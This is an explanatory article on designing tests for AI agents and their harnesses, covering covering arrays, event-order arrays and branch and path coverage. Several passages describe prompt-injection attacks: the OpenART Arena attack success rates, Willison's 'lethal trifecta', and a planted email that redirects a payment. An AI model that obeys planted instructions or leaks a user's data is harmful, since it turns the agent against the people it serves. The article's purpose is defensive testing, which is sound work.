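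Covering all combinations of two to six inputs took 17,000 tests. The team generated and ran them in a few minutes, using a formal specification to work out the correct results. At the frontier prices that Bhardwaj gives, 17,000 agent runs would cost $85,000 to $255,000.

### An early test on an AI agent

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. It contained no language model. Ground staff gave it goals, such as photographing asteroids or running the ion engine. A planner turned the goals into a timed plan, and a separate program, the executive, carried it out.

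*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner. The team listed 20 factors, including the start time of the plan, the state of the camera, the time needed to turn the spacecraft and the seed for the planner's random choices. The values they chose give about 30 billion configurations before constraints are applied. The team covered the pairs of values in 126 tests. Another 119 tests each changed one value from a baseline that was known to work, which made failures easier to explain.

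The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by not finding a plan in time. The team also found bugs in the planner's interfaces with other programs and in its engine, the general reasoning code underneath. The table shows how the team found each kind of problem.

| Kind of bug | Found by changing one value | Found only by pairwise tests | Found in other ways | Share found by the first two |
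|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The one-value and pairwise tests together found 88% of the bugs behind late or incorrect plans, but only half of the interface and engine bugs. The 2004 paper credits these results to pairwise testing, but the one-value tests found 104 of the 193 bugs, and the pairwise tests found only 25 more. Nearly half of those 25 stopped the planner from finding a plan in time. Smith and colleagues suggest that such bugs often come from several constraints interacting, so changing one value is less likely to reveal them.

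The choice of factors helps explain the weaker results for interfaces and engines. The 20 factors mostly describe the situation the planner had to plan for, and include little about how the programs exchanged messages. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* that limited resources led the team to aim its formal tests at the agent's models of the spacecraft. The tests exercised engines and interfaces only as a side effect. Combining more of the 20 factors at a time would have tested their interactions more thoroughly, but would not have added any missing factors.

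The choice of test values also caused problems. The tests allowed at most 20 minutes for a spacecraft turn, but real turns could take more than an hour. One bug depended on the time to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation photographs, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The pairwise tests missed it, and the team found it by luck during system integration. A 3-way array might also have missed it, because the failure occurred only at particular values of all three, and the testers had picked their values largely by intuition.

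Late in the project, the team tried a more targeted approach for one factor, the time at which the agent might have to make a new plan. There were 172,800 possible times. The engineers used their knowledge of the planner to identify 25 times when the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs.

The planner had no faults in flight, but the executive did. On the second day, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine as planned because two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other. This happens only when the two parts run in an unlucky order, which had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. A table of settings doesn't control that order. The browsing agent's table has the same limitation, since none of its eight factors describes the order or timing of events inside the harness.

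### Covering arrays against random choice

The popularity of pairwise testing provoked a backlash. In *Pairwise Testing*, Bach and Schroeder (2006) reject its status as a "best practice". They object to the hype rather than the method, and Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things. The Remote Agent tests support their caution, because complete pairwise coverage did not make up for factors the team had left out or values it had chosen badly.

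Testers could instead choose configurations at random, but a random set may miss pairs of values that a pairwise array is certain to include. If the browsing agent had no constraints and its pairwise array had the minimum of 16 rows, 16 random rows would have a 99% probability of including any given pair of on/off settings. For any given pair of values from two four-valued factors, the probability would be 64%.

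The array's advantage over random rows nearly disappears for triples. Approval mode, task type and text route have 48 possible triples of values. The 16-row array would include 16 of these, or 33%, because every row has a different pair of task type and text route. Sixteen random rows would include 29% on average.

Random rows are most wasteful when only a few combinations are still missing. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker covered every triple in 151 rows with the IPOG algorithm and estimated that random choice would need about 914. But the first 151 random rows would cover about 91% of the triples. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) compares how well the methods hit the combinations that cause failures. When the array's strength matches the number of factors in such a combination, the methods usually differ by only 10%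 to 30%.

*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) proves that when there are no constraints, random testing approaches the effectiveness of covering arrays as the number of factors grows. An array needs more rows when there are more factors, and the same number of random rows is then more likely to include any particular combination. Random testing also gives a minimum probability of detecting a fault at every strength, even if the budget is too small for a complete array.

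Constraints can reverse this result, and Arcuri and Briand show that random testing can then do arbitrarily worse. Suppose an agent has ten on/off switches and a special mode that works only when all ten are on. There are 1,025 valid configurations, and only one uses the special mode. A random row has about a 0.1% chance of being that configuration, while every pairwise array must include it.

### A system with every configuration tested

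In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) compared sampling methods on JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications, with options such as the type of database and the login method. The researchers left out a few options that were hard to automate or of little interest, and tested all 26,256 remaining configurations, so they knew which ones failed. Building the test system took eight person-months, and the tests ran on 80 machines for four nights.

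In total, 9,376 configurations, or 35.7%, failed. Six interaction faults explained 99.1% of these failures. Five of the faults involved two options each, and one involved four. The researchers could then check how many of the six each method would have found.

| Sample | Configurations | Faults found | Average for random samples of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single option | 8 | 2 | 2.18 |
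| Every pair | 41 | 5 | 4.49 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 | 5.28 |
| Every 4-way combination | 374 | 6 | 5.58 |

The sample that covered every triple found the four-option fault by luck, since it included only some of the 4-way combinations. Random sampling did nearly as well as the arrays because most of the faults affected many configurations. The most common, MariaDB with the build tool Gradle, affected 3,519. The rarest, MongoDB with login through social networks, affected 128, about one in 205. A random sample of 41 has an 18% chance of including that pair, while a pairwise sample always includes it.

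JHipster's developers tested the same 12 configurations after every change. These revealed none of the six faults, presumably because the developers had already fixed whatever those configurations could reveal. Random samples of 12 configurations found an average of 2.7 of the six. Teams that rerun a fixed set of agent tests after every change also risk missing faults, and adding a few new random rows each time would reduce that risk.

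JHipster is only one system, and its failures are easier to study than an agent's. A faulty configuration failed every time, and the researchers could detect a failed build without a language model or a person to judge it.

### Do the model and the harness interact?

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies two factors of an agent, its harness and its language model. It tests attacks on all 75 combinations of 15 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with five language models. Each of its more than 10,000 scenarios has a harmless task, which stays the same while an attacking program changes the files, tools, memories and other material around the agent over several rounds. An attack counts as successful only if both a fixed program and a language model judge it so, and 85.0% of attacks met that standard.

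The researchers then split the variation among the 75 success rates by source. If the model and the harness did not interact, a tester could predict each rate by adding one adjustment for the model and one for the harness to the overall average. GPT-5.5 averages 3.5 points above the overall average, and the OpenCode harness averages 5.3 points above it. This predicts about 94% for the pair, but the measured rate was 100%.

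Most predictions of this kind come closer. The choice of model explains 73.6% of the variation, the choice of harness explains 25.2%, and interactions and noise together account for the remaining 1.2%. If these figures are taken at face value, testers could test every harness with one model and every model with one harness, which takes 19 combinations instead of 75, and predict the rest.

However, two outliers account for most of these percentages. The Aider harness accounts for about three quarters of the harness share, and without it the choice of harness would explain only 6% or 7% of the variation. Aider also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 71% against an average of 87%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to do harm. Claude Opus 4.8 was much harder to attack than the other models and accounts for about three quarters of the model share.

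High attack success rates also make interactions hard to detect. With each of two models, Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on 11 of the 15 harnesses. A harness that made these models more vulnerable could hardly have raised the rate.

A more basic problem is that each of the 75 rates is an average over many scenarios, and averages can hide interactions completely. In this invented example, half the attacks arrive by email and half in a file:

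| Combination | Success by email | Success by file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A, model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Harness A, model 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Harness B, model 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Harness B, model 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The result of every attack depends on the harness, the model and the route together, so a tester who knows only two of these can't predict it. A tester who compared only the four averages would conclude that neither the harness nor the model matters, because the averages are all the same.

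OpenART reports a milder case, in which attacks that could change the agent's whole environment succeeded more often than attacks that could change only its instructions. The difference was about two percentage points in simple scenarios and 17 in the most complex ones. An average over all scenarios would hide this dependence on complexity.

Another experiment suggests that many attacks need only one route. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks that could change all eight kinds of material succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for attacks that could change only the files in the agent's workspace. Each failure may still have needed several conditions, because an attack on the workspace can involve several changes, and the attacking program can adjust them after each attempt. OpenART also describes attacks in which each change is harmless until combined with later steps of the task.

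### Three conditions for stolen data

Security specialists have warned about one three-factor interaction in agents. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Meta's "Rule of Two", published later that year, has a similar list, but its third item also includes the ability to change things. It advises that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of the three properties.

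The trifecta and the Rule of Two are hypotheses about which factors matter together, based on how such attacks work rather than on counts of observed failures. They also concern particular kinds of harm. For example, the Rule of Two covers an agent that follows a planted instruction to delete the user's files, but the trifecta does not, because the agent sends nothing to anyone.

The trifecta shows how a pairwise array can miss an important case. The four-row array for the browsing agent's three on/off switches has no row with all three on. Suppose a tester used the same array for the trifecta's three conditions without adding a test with all three on. If the hypothesis is right, the agent could pass all four tests and still be open to data theft.

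It also shows that the number of factors in a failure depends on how the tester lists them. In the browsing agent's table, every configuration includes text written by strangers. The email tool gives the agent both private data and a way to send it out, so switching on this one tool completes the trifecta. An analyst using this table would count one factor, but an analyst with a separate switch for each of the three conditions would count three. Counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies define factors similarly.

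The studies of recalls and NASA software report how many conditions it took to trigger each of many failures. The trifecta, the Rule of Two and OpenART's percentages don't include such counts, so they can't establish that testing pairs, or even 6-way combinations, is enough for agents. Researchers could get counts for agents by taking configurations in which an agent failed, changing one factor at a time, and seeing which changes prevent the failure.

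Chance makes this harder for AI agents than for JHipster. Suppose a planted instruction works in 2% of runs when the user approves every action and in 30% when nothing needs approval. The lack of approval isn't necessary for the failure, but it makes the failure 15 times as likely. Researchers would have to decide how much a factor must change the failure rate to count.

### Setting the strength for the browsing agent

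Without such a count, cost has to play a large part in the decision. The minimum number of rows for strength t is the product of the t largest numbers of values. For the browsing agent, at $5 to $15 per run, this gives:

| Strength | Minimum rows | Cost of running each row once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | $80–240 |
| 3 | 64 | $320–960 |
| 4 | 192 | $960–2,880 |
| 5 | 384 | $1,920–5,760 |
| 6 | 768 | $3,840–11,520 |

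Real arrays may need more rows than this. Because agents vary from run to run, a tester may prefer to repeat a smaller array. Running a 16-row pairwise array 12 times would cost the same as running 192 different rows once each.

A larger array is usually better for finding failures than repeated runs of a smaller one. Suppose a certain pair of settings makes the agent fail in 30% of runs, whatever the other settings are. Running the pairwise array 12 times tests that pair at least 12 times, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 99%. A 4-way array gives the same chance because it also includes every possible pair at least 12 times, each time with different values of other factors. It also includes every possible triple at least three times, whereas the pairwise array omits most triples of site, task and text route, however often the tester repeats it.

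Repeats are better for measuring how often one configuration fails. A tester could therefore run the 4-way array once, then repeat the rows that failed and those that matter most, such as purchases without approval. If 192 rows are too many to run, the tester can use a mixed-strength array, which applies the higher strength only to the factors behind a specific concern, such as the trifecta.

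## Testing the order of actions

Each row of a covering array lists settings, not events, so the array can guarantee that some row has both the email tool and the file tool on, but not that the agent reads an email before it opens a file. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) points out that testers who use ordinary covering arrays assume that order has no effect on whether a test reveals a fault.

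The order of an agent's actions can determine whether anything goes wrong. In the earlier attack, an email asks for a new emergency contact and a chat message asks for a deposit to that contact. With the same configuration, the attacker gets the money only if the agent acts on the email first; otherwise the money goes to the person the user chose.

### Covering every order of three events

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues introduced the sequence covering array, a design for testing the order of events, in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. An event is anything that happens during a test, such as a click or the arrival of a message. Each row lists every event once, in some order. For any t events, every possible relative order appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between.

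When t is 2, two rows are always enough: any list of the events, and the same list reversed. Larger values of t need more rows. Suppose a tester wants to vary the order of four events: an email arrives (E), a chat message arrives (M), a calendar note appears (N), and the user adds an instruction (U). They have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. There are four ways to choose three of the events, and each three have six orders. A row shows only one order of any three events, so the array needs at least six rows. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues print one with exactly six, shown here with the agent's events:

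| Row | Full order | Order of E, M, N | Order of E, M, U | Order of E, N, U | Order of M, N, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E U M N | E M N | E U M | E U N | U M N |
| 2 | M E N U | M E N | M E U | E N U | M N U |
| 3 | M U N E | M N E | M U E | U N E | M U N |
| 4 | N E M U | N E M | E M U | N E U | N M U |
| 5 | N U M E | N M E | U M E | N U E | N U M |
| 6 | U E N M | E N M | U E M | U E N | U N M |

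Each of the last four columns contains all six orders of its three events. If the attack works only when the email comes first, the chat message second and the calendar note last, only row 1 can reveal it. A two-row array contains only two of these six orders, so it could easily miss the attack.

Testers at a US Air Force base previously used a simpler design, in which each row shifts every event by one place. With four events, its four rows cover every order of two events but only half the orders of three events. If A, B and C start in that order, shifting them can produce B, C, A and C, A, B, but never A, C, B.

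### Longer lists of events

For more events, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues use a greedy program. It generates many random orderings and adds the one that contains the most missing t-event orders to the table as a row. It then adds the reverse of that ordering as the next row, and repeats both steps until no t-event orders are missing. The reversed row covers as many new orders as the original because the program always adds rows in these pairs, so if an order is missing, its reverse is too.

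The number of rows grows slowly with the number of events. A random ordering puts three given events in a given order with probability 1/6, so the average ordering covers a sixth of the three-event orders still missing, and the best covers at least that many. Ten events have 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 three-event orders. If each row covers at least a sixth of the orders still missing, none remain after 37 rows, and the program needed only 14.

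These sizes come from a second article by the same group, *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* (2012):

| Events | Possible orderings | Rows for every 3-event order | Rows for every 4-event order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 26 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 12 | 50 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 66 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 16 | 78 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 22 | 120 |
| 80 | 7.2 × 10^118 | 42 | 250 |

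NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* offers ready-made arrays and notes that other researchers have improved on them.

Sixteen runs would cover every order of any three of the browsing agent's 12 actions if, in each run, the agent performed every action exactly once and in the order the tester chose.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The method suited the system its inventors developed it for, an Air Force system with a laptop and five peripheral devices. Each test had eight steps: start the system, open an application, run a scan and connect each of the five devices. People carried out the steps by hand, so they could follow any order the equipment allowed. About 7,000 of the 40,320 possible orders were valid and different enough to matter.

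The team left out the first step and generated 12 rows for the other seven. In six of them, the scan came before opening the application, which is impossible. The team swapped steps in some of these six rows, replaced others with several valid versions, and ended with 18 tests. The tests revealed several errors that could not be explained by the order of any two events.

An agent repeats actions. It may click thirty times in a run, or pay for an order, see an error page and pay again. A row that contains each action only once can't test for a double payment. *GUI Interaction Testing*, by Yuan, Cohen and Memon, allows repeats by using an ordinary covering array, with each position in the sequence as a factor and the possible events as its values. With three drawing commands and four positions there are 81 sequences, and nine rows cover every pair of commands in every pair of positions. More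 events require more rows. For the browsing agent's 12 actions, the array would need at least 12² = 144 rows at strength 2 and 1,728 at strength 3.

An agent also chooses the order of its actions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's written requests sometimes failed to make an agent use even one particular tool, and getting it to perform 12 actions in a prescribed order would be much harder. The tester has more control over what happens to the agent, such as when a message arrives.

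The third assumption, that events need not be adjacent, fits agents better. NIST's researchers reviewed reports of failures that involved sequences and found that the failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. A hostile comment that an agent reads at step 3 normally stays in the record that the harness passes to the model, so it can still influence step 15. But events in between can also matter. For example, the harness may remove the comment when it shortens a long record. A sequence covering array doesn't control what comes between the events it covers.

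### Impossible orders and systems that remember

The Air Force team had to repair invalid rows by hand. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) avoid this by starting from a labelled transition system, a diagram of a system's states with arrows that show which events can happen in each state. In a diagram of a shop site, for example, no path would lead to payment while the basket was empty, so no test would attempt it. The method first works out which sequences of t events are possible, then generates tests that include them all. This is stricter than transition coverage, which only requires the tests to follow every arrow.

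*Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) defines the required sequences with automata, which are simple state machines. It also uses the results of earlier tests to choose between exploring new behaviour and following up on what those tests revealed.

Order can matter between tests as well as within them. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (2023), Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a program that reads and writes a file. The program fails if it fills the file from the beginning and then tries to continue writing from the end. A pairwise array of six tests includes both kinds of write, but in the wrong order, so running the tests from top to bottom misses the failure, and swapping those two tests reveals it.

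They prove that, for such systems, a tester must run two complete pairwise arrays in succession to test every pair of settings followed, at some later point, by every pair of settings. Two are enough because the first pair must appear somewhere in the first array and the second pair somewhere in the second. A series of three pairs needs three arrays, and so on.

This applies to an agent that remembers earlier runs. Suppose the browsing agent's memory stays on and the tester varies the other seven factors. These factors have 184 possible pairs of values, which makes 184² = 33,856 ordered series of two pairs. A pairwise array for the seven factors has at least 16 rows, so two passes through the array could cover all the series in as few as 32 runs. This works only if the tester keeps the memory between runs, whereas testers often clear it to keep runs independent.

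Some failures occur only when one particular step immediately follows another. To find these, the same paper describes arranging the rows so that every row directly follows every row, including itself. An array of k rows then takes k² + 1 runs, or 257 for 16 rows. The paper's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, three of whom died. One fault appeared when an operator selected x-rays by mistake, switched to an electron beam and started treatment within eight seconds. Tests of adjacent steps would have included that sequence, but only if the testers had listed the delay as a factor. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker acknowledge that they knew about the flaw when they designed the example.

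### How many events real bugs need

Any array that covers long sequences of events requires many tests, so testers need to know how many events a typical failure involves. The closest precedents for agents that click through websites are studies of graphical programs and mobile phones.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight desktop programs. They planted faults in four office programs written by students and looked for real crashes in four open-source programs. They first ran every sequence of two events and set aside the faults this revealed. Then they generated sequences of ten events, with repeats allowed, from covering arrays of increasing strength. The study took more than 1.2 million test runs.

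The longer sequences found 307 of the remaining 427 planted faults, or 72%, and 11 new crashes. Strength-2 arrays alone found 233 of the 307, although the two-event tests had missed all of them. Each ten-event sequence contains many orders of three or more events and starts most pairs of events from a state that a two-event test never reaches. Higher strength still helped. In the word processor, strength 3 found 39 faults, compared with 17 at strength 2. Strength 3 also found all 11 crashes, seven more than strength 2.

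One of the crashes was in FreeMind, a program for drawing diagrams of ideas. It happens when the user gives an item a cloud-shaped outline and adds a child item, in either order, and then adds a parent item. Clicking "undo" just before adding the parent prevents the crash. A fault in the paint program needed at least four events, because the eraser's wrong size is visible only if there is something on the canvas to erase.

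The strongest arrays required many test sequences, and smaller selections chosen by weaker rules sometimes triggered as many crashes. For one group of events in the planning program GanttProject, 5,964 sequences triggered three crashes, and a selection of about 169 of those sequences triggered the same three. The selection only had to include every three-event order somewhere, with at least one other event in between, rather than in every set of positions.

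Another GanttProject crash happened when the user created a second task before the program had finished processing the first, which took longer in large projects. An agent that clicks before a page has finished loading could cause the same kind of failure, and an array of events doesn't control their timing.

*Black-Box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays* (Ratliff, 2018) examined 592 reports of Android security vulnerabilities. Events alone could reveal 49 of them (8.3%). Most of these needed only one event, as the interaction rule would predict. Arrays covering every order of three events would catch about 90% of the 49, and arrays covering every order of four events would catch them all. In a typical three-event case, switching a phone to its guest account, changing the Wi-Fi settings and switching back changes the owner's settings.

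Ratliff's figures are less reassuring for agents than they look. They exclude vulnerabilities that also depended on particular data, but an agent's failures often depend on the content of a message. Ratliff also had to judge many cases from brief descriptions, and 49 cases are too few to rule out failures that need five or more events.

The thesis also tested two lock-screen apps, using 72 sequences for the 11 events listed for the first app. In Microsoft's Next Lock Screen, opening the camera and then returning to the lock screen made the phone's home screen appear briefly, but long enough for someone to open another app and uninstall the lock from there. In Super Locker, an intruder could get in by opening the emergency-call screen and immediately pressing the camera button. The array didn't guarantee that these two events would be adjacent, so finding this fault was partly luck.

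The two studies give different impressions because they count different failures. Yuan and colleagues excluded every failure that two events could reveal, while Ratliff included failures with a single trigger. Together, the studies suggest starting with three-event orders and using sequences much longer than three events, since the extra events add little work and provide context.

### The order of answer options

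Chandrasekaran and colleagues have already used a sequence covering array directly on a language model. They presented the options of multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo in six orders, which are the six rows of the four-event array above. The method's assumptions hold here because each option appears once and the tester sets the order.

For four of the eight subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternatives to the original order. A question counts as order-sensitive here if at least one of those alternatives changed the model's answer. Testing the six orders identified 78% of the order-sensitive questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra.

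This is a good result from about a quarter of the runs, but it doesn't show that the array was responsible, because the study didn't compare it with six orders chosen at random. Chance also affects the figures, since an inconsistent model has more opportunities to change its answer in 23 attempts than in six. In algebra, the model answered 21% of the original questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. If it was guessing, its answers would have varied regardless of the order.

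A tester could use the same design for lists that the agent sees all at once, such as search results or tool descriptions. This is easier than controlling the order of events over time.

### Influencing what an agent does first

The least intrusive approach is to let the agent run freely and count the orders that occur. Ratliff wrote a program that lists every order of t events in a set of tests and divides the number found by the number possible. The browsing agent's 12 actions have 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 orders of three different actions, and a tester could count how many appear in the trajectories. Some will be missing because they are impossible, and others because the agent rarely chooses them. The tester has to intervene to learn what would happen in those rare cases.

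One way to test the order of actions is to control when content arrives. Piparia, Adamo and colleagues do something similar for phones in *Combinatorial Testing of Context Aware Android Applications*, where they interleave actions in an app with outside changes, such as a lost network connection. For an agent, the tester could deliver the email, chat message, calendar note and user instruction in each of the array's six orders. Arrival order could also be added as a six-value factor to the browsing agent's pairwise array, which would raise the minimum from 16 rows to 24.

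Messages that would normally arrive hours apart have to fit into one short test run, so they may interfere with each other more than they would in practice. The agent may also open its inbox only after all the messages have arrived, and read the newest first. The tester therefore needs to check the trajectory to see the order in which the agent read them.

Staged tool results give closer control. The tester replaces a tool with a stand-in that returns a harmless page on the first call, a page with a planted instruction on the second, and an error on the third. The agent receives the results in that order whatever it asks for, as long as it makes three calls. But the results may not fit the requests. An agent that has just put shoes in a basket might receive a page with an empty basket, and respond to the contradiction instead of the planted instruction. The tester can reduce this problem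 by using the site's real pages and adding only the planted instruction, but then has less control over what else the agent reads.

The third option is to start from a replayed partial trajectory. The tester saves the record of a run up to, say, step 8, and restores the websites, files and accounts to their state at that step. The harness then passes the saved record to the model as its own history, and the agent continues from there. This fixes the order of the first eight steps, and the tester can run many continuations from the same point without repeating them.

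If the history comes from an older model or the tester wrote it by hand, the current model might never have taken those steps, and its next action may be unlike anything it would do in its own run. Restoring the environment can also be difficult because logins expire and prices change.

Even with a realistic history, the result applies only to runs that reach that point. If the agent leaks private data in 40% of continuations, but only one ordinary run in 200 reaches that point, leaks by this route would occur in 0.2% of ordinary runs. If the tester wrote the history by hand, replaying it can estimate the 40% leak rate but not how often ordinary runs reach that point.

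## Measuring branch and path coverage

Testers choose the rows of a covering array before running any tests, but they measure structural coverage afterwards. In an agent, the structure can be the harness's code or the sequences of actions the agent takes. Programmers developed the usual coverage criteria for code, so the harness is the easier place to begin.

### Six criteria on one small graph

A control-flow graph shows the order in which the parts of a program can run. The one below describes a check that the browsing agent's harness might make before every action.

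| Step | What the harness does | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks whether the record of the run is too long | B if it is, C if not |
| B | Shortens the record | C |
| C | Checks whether the action is a purchase and the user has not approved it | D if both are true, E if not |
| D | Stops the action | E |
| E | Ends the check | none |

The graph has five steps, six arrows between them and four complete routes: ACE, ABCE, ACDE and ABCDE. Six common criteria demand different numbers of tests:

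| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every step | 1 |
| Branch coverage | Take every outcome of every decision | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself | 3 |
| Basis-path coverage | Take a set of routes from which a tester can construct all the others | 3 |
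| Prime-path coverage | Take every prime path (defined below) | 4 |
| Full path coverage | Take every complete route | 4 |

An unapproved purchase late in a long run follows path ABCDE and gives complete statement coverage, but it doesn't show whether the harness lets a legitimate action through. Branch coverage requires a second test to check this, such as an approved purchase early in a run.

MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the two conditions in step C can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough here. The harness should stop an unapproved purchase, but let through an approved purchase and an unapproved search. Aviation authorities often require MC/DC for safety-critical aircraft software.

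The number of routes in a basis is the number of arrows minus the number of steps, plus two, so here it is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. ACE, ABCE and ACDE form a basis. The arrows of the fourth route, ABCDE, are those of ABCE plus those of ACDE, minus those of ACE. A tester who runs only the three basis routes never tries ABCDE, the route that combines a shortened record with a stopped action.

A path through the graph is simple if it visits no step twice, except that it may end where it began. A prime path is a simple path that isn't part of a longer simple path. In a graph without loops, the prime paths are the complete routes from start to end. *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how version 15 of GCC, a widely used compiler, measures prime path coverage.

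One criterion implies another if every set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Full path coverage implies prime-path and basis-path coverage. Each of these implies branch coverage, which implies statement coverage. MC/DC also implies branch coverage, but MC/DC and basis-path coverage don't imply each other, because the three MC/DC tests may follow only two routes, and basis-path tests need not vary the conditions within step C separately.

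Kvalsvik proves that prime-path coverage implies MC/DC, but the proof applies only to graphs where each condition has its own step. Splitting step C into "is it a purchase?" and "has the user approved it?" would give the example six complete routes instead of four.

Even full path coverage can miss a fault. Suppose shortening the record deletes the message in which the user approved a purchase, so the harness wrongly stops approved purchases late in long runs. A tester could cover all four routes with unapproved purchases and harmless searches, and every test would pass.

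### Why complete path coverage is out of reach

Suppose a program makes 20 independent yes/no decisions in a row. One test in which every answer is yes and another in which every answer is no will together cover every branch. Full path coverage needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 tests, and prime-path coverage needs as many because the program has no loops. By default, GCC stops analyzing a function once it has counted 250,000 paths, so even 18 such decisions are too many.

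Combinatorial testing offers a compromise. If a separate on/off setting controls each decision, a pairwise array covers every pair of outcomes in eight tests.

Such a pair is enough to trigger some faults. Kvalsvik repeats an example from the computer scientist John Regehr, in which a function receives a number. If the number is above 10, the function erases a stored memory address. If the number is below 20, it reads from that address. Tests with 5 and 25 cover both outcomes of both decisions, but they pass. Any whole number from 11 to 19 triggers the fault, because the function erases the address and then tries to read from it.

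Regehr's function also has an infeasible path, one that appears in the graph but that no input can follow. To skip both instructions, the number would have to be at most 10 and at least 20, so path coverage of this function can't exceed 75%.

No algorithm can identify every infeasible path in every program, so testers often don't know whether an uncovered path is infeasible or merely untested. Tools that analyse code without running it can set an upper limit on what tests could reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes such limits as often highly inaccurate.

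Loops add paths because an agent's harness repeats its checks at every step of a run. With four routes through the small check, a run of 20 steps can follow any of 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) paths. If nothing limits the number of steps, the number of paths is infinite.

Prime-path coverage keeps the number of required paths finite. Suppose the harness starts (S), tries a tool call (T), waits before retrying if the call fails (W), and exits when it succeeds (X). The prime paths are STX, STW, TWT, WTW and WTX. Two tests cover all five, one in which the first try succeeds and one in which the third does. Tests for prime-path coverage must skip each loop, enter it and repeat it, but they need not try every number of repetitions. They could still miss a fault that appears only on the tenth retry.

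The number of prime paths can still be large. Kvalsvik counts 17 in a short function that searches a sorted list. In *Efficient Prime Paths Generation* (2026), a graph with only four consecutive two-way decisions has 16.

### From covered combinations to covered branches

NIST gives a condition under which tests that cover enough combinations of settings must also take every branch. Let M be the share of all t-way combinations that the tests include. Each branch runs for some share of all t-way combinations, and B is the smallest of these shares. The condition is that M + B is greater than 1.

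Tests that cover a share M of the combinations leave out a share 1 − M. If a branch runs for more than 1 − M of the combinations, the tests must include at least one combination that triggers it.

The two conditions in step C have four combinations, and the harness stops the action in only one of them, so B is 0.25. If the tests include three of the four, M is 0.75 and M + B is 1, and the missing combination may be the one that stops the action. If the tests include all four, M + B is 1.25, so they must take both branches.

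For a covering array of strength t, M is 1, so the condition holds for any B above zero. If an array still misses a branch, the branch may depend on more than t factors, or the tester may have left out a factor or value. NIST advises changing the values or raising the strength.

For an agent, a missing factor is a likely explanation. Some harness code runs only when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist or omits a required argument. None of the browsing agent's eight factors determines whether this happens, so a tester could run all 3,072 configurations without triggering that code.

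### What ten harnesses leave untested

The harness is an ordinary program, so all six criteria apply to it unchanged. Xiong and colleagues measured line coverage, which is close to statement coverage, and branch coverage in the ten open-source agents where they planted faults. They concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, directly or through later calculations, because this is where the harness interprets replies and decides what to do with them. On average, this code makes up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches.

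On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of these lines and took 41% of these branches, which helps explain their mutation score of 34%. The projects differed widely, with line coverage of this code at 5% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, and 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code. The tests also covered only 49% of lines and 37% of branches in the projects as a whole, so developers don't neglect this code in particular.

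The researchers then examined a random sample of 700 decisions that depend on model output. The tests took every outcome of 26% of them and some outcomes of 25%, and never reached the other 50%. The share with every outcome tested depended on what the decision was for:

| Purpose of the decision | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 38% (63 of 165) |
| Processing the results of actions | 18% (16 of 87) |
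| Recovering from errors | 18% (9 of 51) |
| Coordinating steps and agents | 14% (14 of 98) |

Rules that permit or forbid an action had better coverage, with every outcome tested for 15 of the 30 sampled. Xiong and colleagues suggest that decisions get more thorough tests when their inputs are easy to write down. A tool call has a fixed format, so developers can easily prepare valid and invalid examples, but to test error recovery they may have to recreate a series of earlier steps.

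### Scripted model replies

A tester can reach this code by using a scripted stand-in for the model instead of waiting for the real model to make a mistake. To test step C of the small check, the tester scripts two replies, a request for a product search followed by a request for a purchase. The harness processes both as though a real model had produced them. The test then checks that the shop received no order. A second test uses a script with an approved purchase and checks that the harness lets the order through.

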